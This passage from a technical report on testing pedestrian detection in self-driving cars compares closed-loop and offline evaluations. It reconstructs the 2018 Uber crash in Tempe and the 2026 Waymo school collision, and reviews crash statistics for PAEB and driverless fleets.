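| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The networks failed 224 of the 270 closed-loop tests, and offline testing had caught only 74 of those failures. In one scenario, every steering error was below 1 degree, but the errors added up and the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane. Only two networks passed a closed-loop scenario that they had failed offline. Each did so once, and both times the road was too short for the car to drift any farther.

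Part of the disagreement comes from the offline limit. The group calculated the 2.5-degree limit for a car at 30 km/h, and a faster car drifts farther in the same time. They say that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion that offline testing is too optimistic. They also looked for conditions, such as types of road, under which an offline test could replace a closed-loop test. The best rule they found predicted agreement correctly only 71% of the time.

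These are old steering networks, and the result applies only partly to pedestrian detectors. A steering error moves the car immediately, whereas a badly placed bounding box may have no effect. A pedestrian missed at 60 metres also appears larger and becomes easier to detect as the car approaches. Kaul and colleagues point out that a car in a closed-loop test can compensate for errors by replanning. It can do so only while there is still room to brake.

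Newer studies compare complete driving programs. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) took eight of them and compared their scores on NAVSIM, which rates planned paths without letting the car drive them, with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation. The rank correlations with the closed-loop score were:

| Score without a closed loop | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Combined safety and progress score | 0.90 |
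| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
| Distance from the recorded human path (lower is better) | −0.36 |

The collision score was a worse guide to the closed-loop score than the distance the car covered. The researchers attributed this to a ceiling effect, since nearly all the programs did very well on collisions. But with only eight programs, the true correlation for the collision score could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. A car can also lose closed-loop points for running out of time, so the closed-loop score isn't a count of people hit.

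*iPad* (2025), which describes a network that plans the car's path itself, even reports the reverse relationship. The researchers tested 20 saved versions of each of two variants, and versions with better collision scores on recordings tended to drive worse in the closed loop. They suspect this is because the other road users in the recordings follow their stored paths whatever the car does, so a sensible plan that relies on somebody slowing down would count as a collision.

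A perfect detector would not be enough to prevent crashes either. *TeraSim* (2025) gave the planning software of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, the true position of every object and the true state of every traffic light, so no crash could have come from a missed object. In simulated traffic, the software still crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human crash rate used for comparison. That ratio depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and it covers crashes of every kind.

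*Check Your Blind Spots* used the same detector throughout and changed only where it searched in the camera image. One method searched wherever an undetected object would change the car's plan. It had 2 preventable collisions in 465 simulated drives, compared with 5 to 8 for four alternatives, including one that ran the detector at the camera's full resolution. It also caused the fewest unnecessary hard stops. The difference in collisions may be chance, since even a gap as large as 2 against 8 would arise about one time in nine if the methods were equally safe.

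Among scores for detectors themselves, the spatial-constraint score by Liao and colleagues tracked simulated collisions closely, but for all road users together.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.)

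The radar first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 107 metres away. The laser scanner, or lidar, then followed her until the end:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
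| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" typical of its category. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to follow that lane. An object in the category "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the category changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The sensors had recorded Herzberg moving steadily across the road, but after each change the software started predicting again from a single position, which can't show movement.

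The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. To predict that such a person would cross, it had to rely on their measured speed, and its classification of them had to stay the same.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared ghost braking, and it expected the employee to step in. The car did not warn the employee when the delay began.

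By the end of that second, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

The recorded speeds suggest that the car had about 22 metres left when the delay began. According to the Tempe police, it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. But Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h.

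The car needed a correct prediction earlier. At 2.6 seconds before impact it still had about 50 metres, and it could have stopped in about 42 even under Uber's braking limits. That was the last moment when it could have stopped within those limits, and it had detected Herzberg three seconds before then.

The NTSB gives the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, and criticises the company for not managing the known limits of its software.

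Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the braking system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the system on. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results are a best case, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the test car had been going slightly faster than 69 km/h, the system's stated upper speed for pedestrians.

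After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres and stopped in time.

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before. If each trip were an independent test, this record would show only that such a crash happens less than once in about 17,000 trips.

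### Which requirements would have caught the failure

Whether the detector "missed" Herzberg depends on the matching rule. The table applies the requirements and tests from earlier sections to her case:

| Requirement or test | Would it have caught the failure? |
|---|---|
| Miss rate, any category counts | No. The car tracked her until the impact |
| Miss rate, only "pedestrian" counts | Yes, if the test images included people pushing bicycles at night |
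| RQ1 of the crossing study | No. It covers only people on a crossing or within a metre of it |
| Position error of at most 50 cm | Probably not. It limits errors in where a person is, not in where she is going |
| Limit on how long a wrong prediction may last, like the limit for lane-keeping | Yes. The predictions were wrong for more than four seconds |
| Comparison of the plans made with true and with detected objects | Probably. With a stable category, the software might have predicted her path |
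| FMVSS 127 | Partly. No test has a person with a bicycle, or anyone crossing from the left in the dark |

Uber's software and the crossing study contained much the same assumption about where people cross. A detector that met all five of the study's requirements could have been part of the same crash.

The American test with a child running out from behind parked cars would probably have exposed the braking delay, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in one second and the test allows no contact. A detection score would not have exposed it, because the delay came after detection. SMIRK had also detected the running woman before the collision.

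### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of that car, behind a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked and hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries. The account doesn't include when the taxi detected her.

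Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo as saying that the taxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo adds that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB account confirms the initial speed but not these other figures.

If Waymo's speeds are right and the taxi braked at 8 metres per second squared, it began braking about 3.2 metres before contact and needed 3.6 metres to stop. Braking 0.06 seconds earlier would have prevented the collision. Driving at 15 mph would also have prevented it, because the taxi could then have stopped in 2.8 metres. The taxi had left a 15 mph zone only about 12 metres before the point of impact.

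NHTSA (2026) has opened an investigation, which according to Blad will examine how the taxis are supposed to behave around schools. A faster detector or a lower speed could have prevented this collision, and the injury alone doesn't show whether the detector was too slow or the taxi too fast.

### PAEB in traffic, by day and by night

Crash statistics cover far more cases, but in less detail. The usual method compares cars with and without PAEB. Researchers seldom know how far each car has driven, so they use crashes that PAEB cannot influence, such as being hit from behind, as a measure of exposure:

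reduction = 1 − (pedestrian crashes ÷ control crashes, with PAEB) ÷ (pedestrian crashes ÷ control crashes, without PAEB)

If cars with PAEB have 90 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 control crashes and other cars have 100, the reduction is 10%.

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that vehicles with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 30% fewer with injuries, than vehicles without it. According to the abstract of *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, the study used models on which PAEB was optional, applied the control-crash method and also compared crashes per insured vehicle year. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that the reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads in the dark, but that the study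 found no difference on unlit roads at night.

A much larger study found a smaller effect. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million cars with police reports from 16 states. The study comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. Nine carmakers supplied the data, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analysed it under the partners' direction.

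| Crashes with people outside a vehicle | Reduction with PAEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 7.9% | 2.1–13.3% |
| Serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

By comparison, automatic braking for vehicles reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1% in the same study.

The PARTS figure may be so far below 27% for several reasons. PARTS also counts cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems may not recognise. It adjusts its estimates downwards for cars from 2020 onwards, because new cars tend to have fewer crashes for other reasons. In the IIHS study, buyers who paid extra for PAEB may have been more careful drivers, although the control crashes should correct for part of this.

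PARTS found no evidence that the effect varied with lighting, but this does not contradict the IIHS result. If a fifth of the crashes in the PARTS data had happened on unlit roads, the interval for those crashes alone would run from about −2% to 19%, a range that includes both no effect and twice the average effect. PARTS also used a statistical test that is less likely to detect differences, and it says the sample may have been too small.

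We can learn little about the newest cars from either study. The PARTS data end with model year 2023, and the estimates for 2020 to 2023 were higher than for older cars, though not significantly. AAA, the American motorists' association, found in track tests that PAEB at night had generally improved since 2019 but still varied from car to car.

The crash reductions do not measure how many pedestrians the detectors find. The PARTS data show whether a car was built with PAEB, but not whether the system was on when the crash happened. A driver who brakes first prevents a crash with or without PAEB. And if PAEB slows the car from 50 to 20 km/h but the pedestrian is still injured, the crash counts the same as if the car had not slowed.

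### Injury rates of driverless fleets

A driverless car has nobody on board to correct its mistakes, so its crash rate reflects the whole system more directly. Most of the published comparisons concern Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise them:

| Distance without a driver | Compared with | Result |
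|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million miles | Human crash rates | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, 55% fewer reported to police |
| 25.3 million miles | Insurance claims against human drivers | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer claims for damage |
| 56.7 million miles | Human rates for eleven types of crash | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions |

Waymo's own researchers made the crash comparisons and produced the claims study with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo also supplies the mileage. The claims result hardly changed when they compared Waymo only with recent cars that have driver assistance (90% and 86%), so the advantage isn't simply due to older cars in the human figures.

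The overall percentages include injuries to people in vehicles, so they do not measure how often Waymo's cars injure pedestrians. A separate rate for pedestrians is less certain because it is based on far fewer events.

Even the largest driverless fleet has driven too few miles to show whether it kills fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. By December 2025, Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles without a driver. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024 amount to about 2.1 per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would kill about 0.4 pedestrians in 170.7 million miles. The rate is higher in cities, where Waymo operates, but showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is below the national average would take about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death.

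*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the share of crashes that fall into each type, so it doesn't need mileage data and can include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. But a share can't show whether pedestrians are safer. If a fleet halved its crashes of every type, the share involving pedestrians would stay the same.

### Data that could isolate the detector

A low injury rate can come from a good detector, from slow driving, or from a planner that keeps its distance from parked cars. To separate these causes, researchers would need logs of ordinary encounters with pedestrians as well as of crashes. Each log would need the raw sensor data, detections, predicted paths and braking commands, all timestamped by the same clock. It would also need an independent record of where the person was, because a detector's output doesn't include the people it missed.

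With such logs, engineers could replay the same encounters with two detectors and change nothing else. This works well until the detectors would make the car behave differently. After that, a simulator has to estimate what the pedestrian would have done.

Researchers could test a new detector directly on the road by installing it in a randomly chosen half of a fleet and changing nothing else. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 10% reduction in pedestrian crashes, they would need to wait until the unchanged half had about 1,500 of them. PARTS had 4,173 injury crashes among cars with PAEB, collected over eight years from nine manufacturers. A single manufacturer would therefore have to count something more frequent, such as how often the car brakes later than it should for a person in its path, and show separately that late braking predicts injuries.
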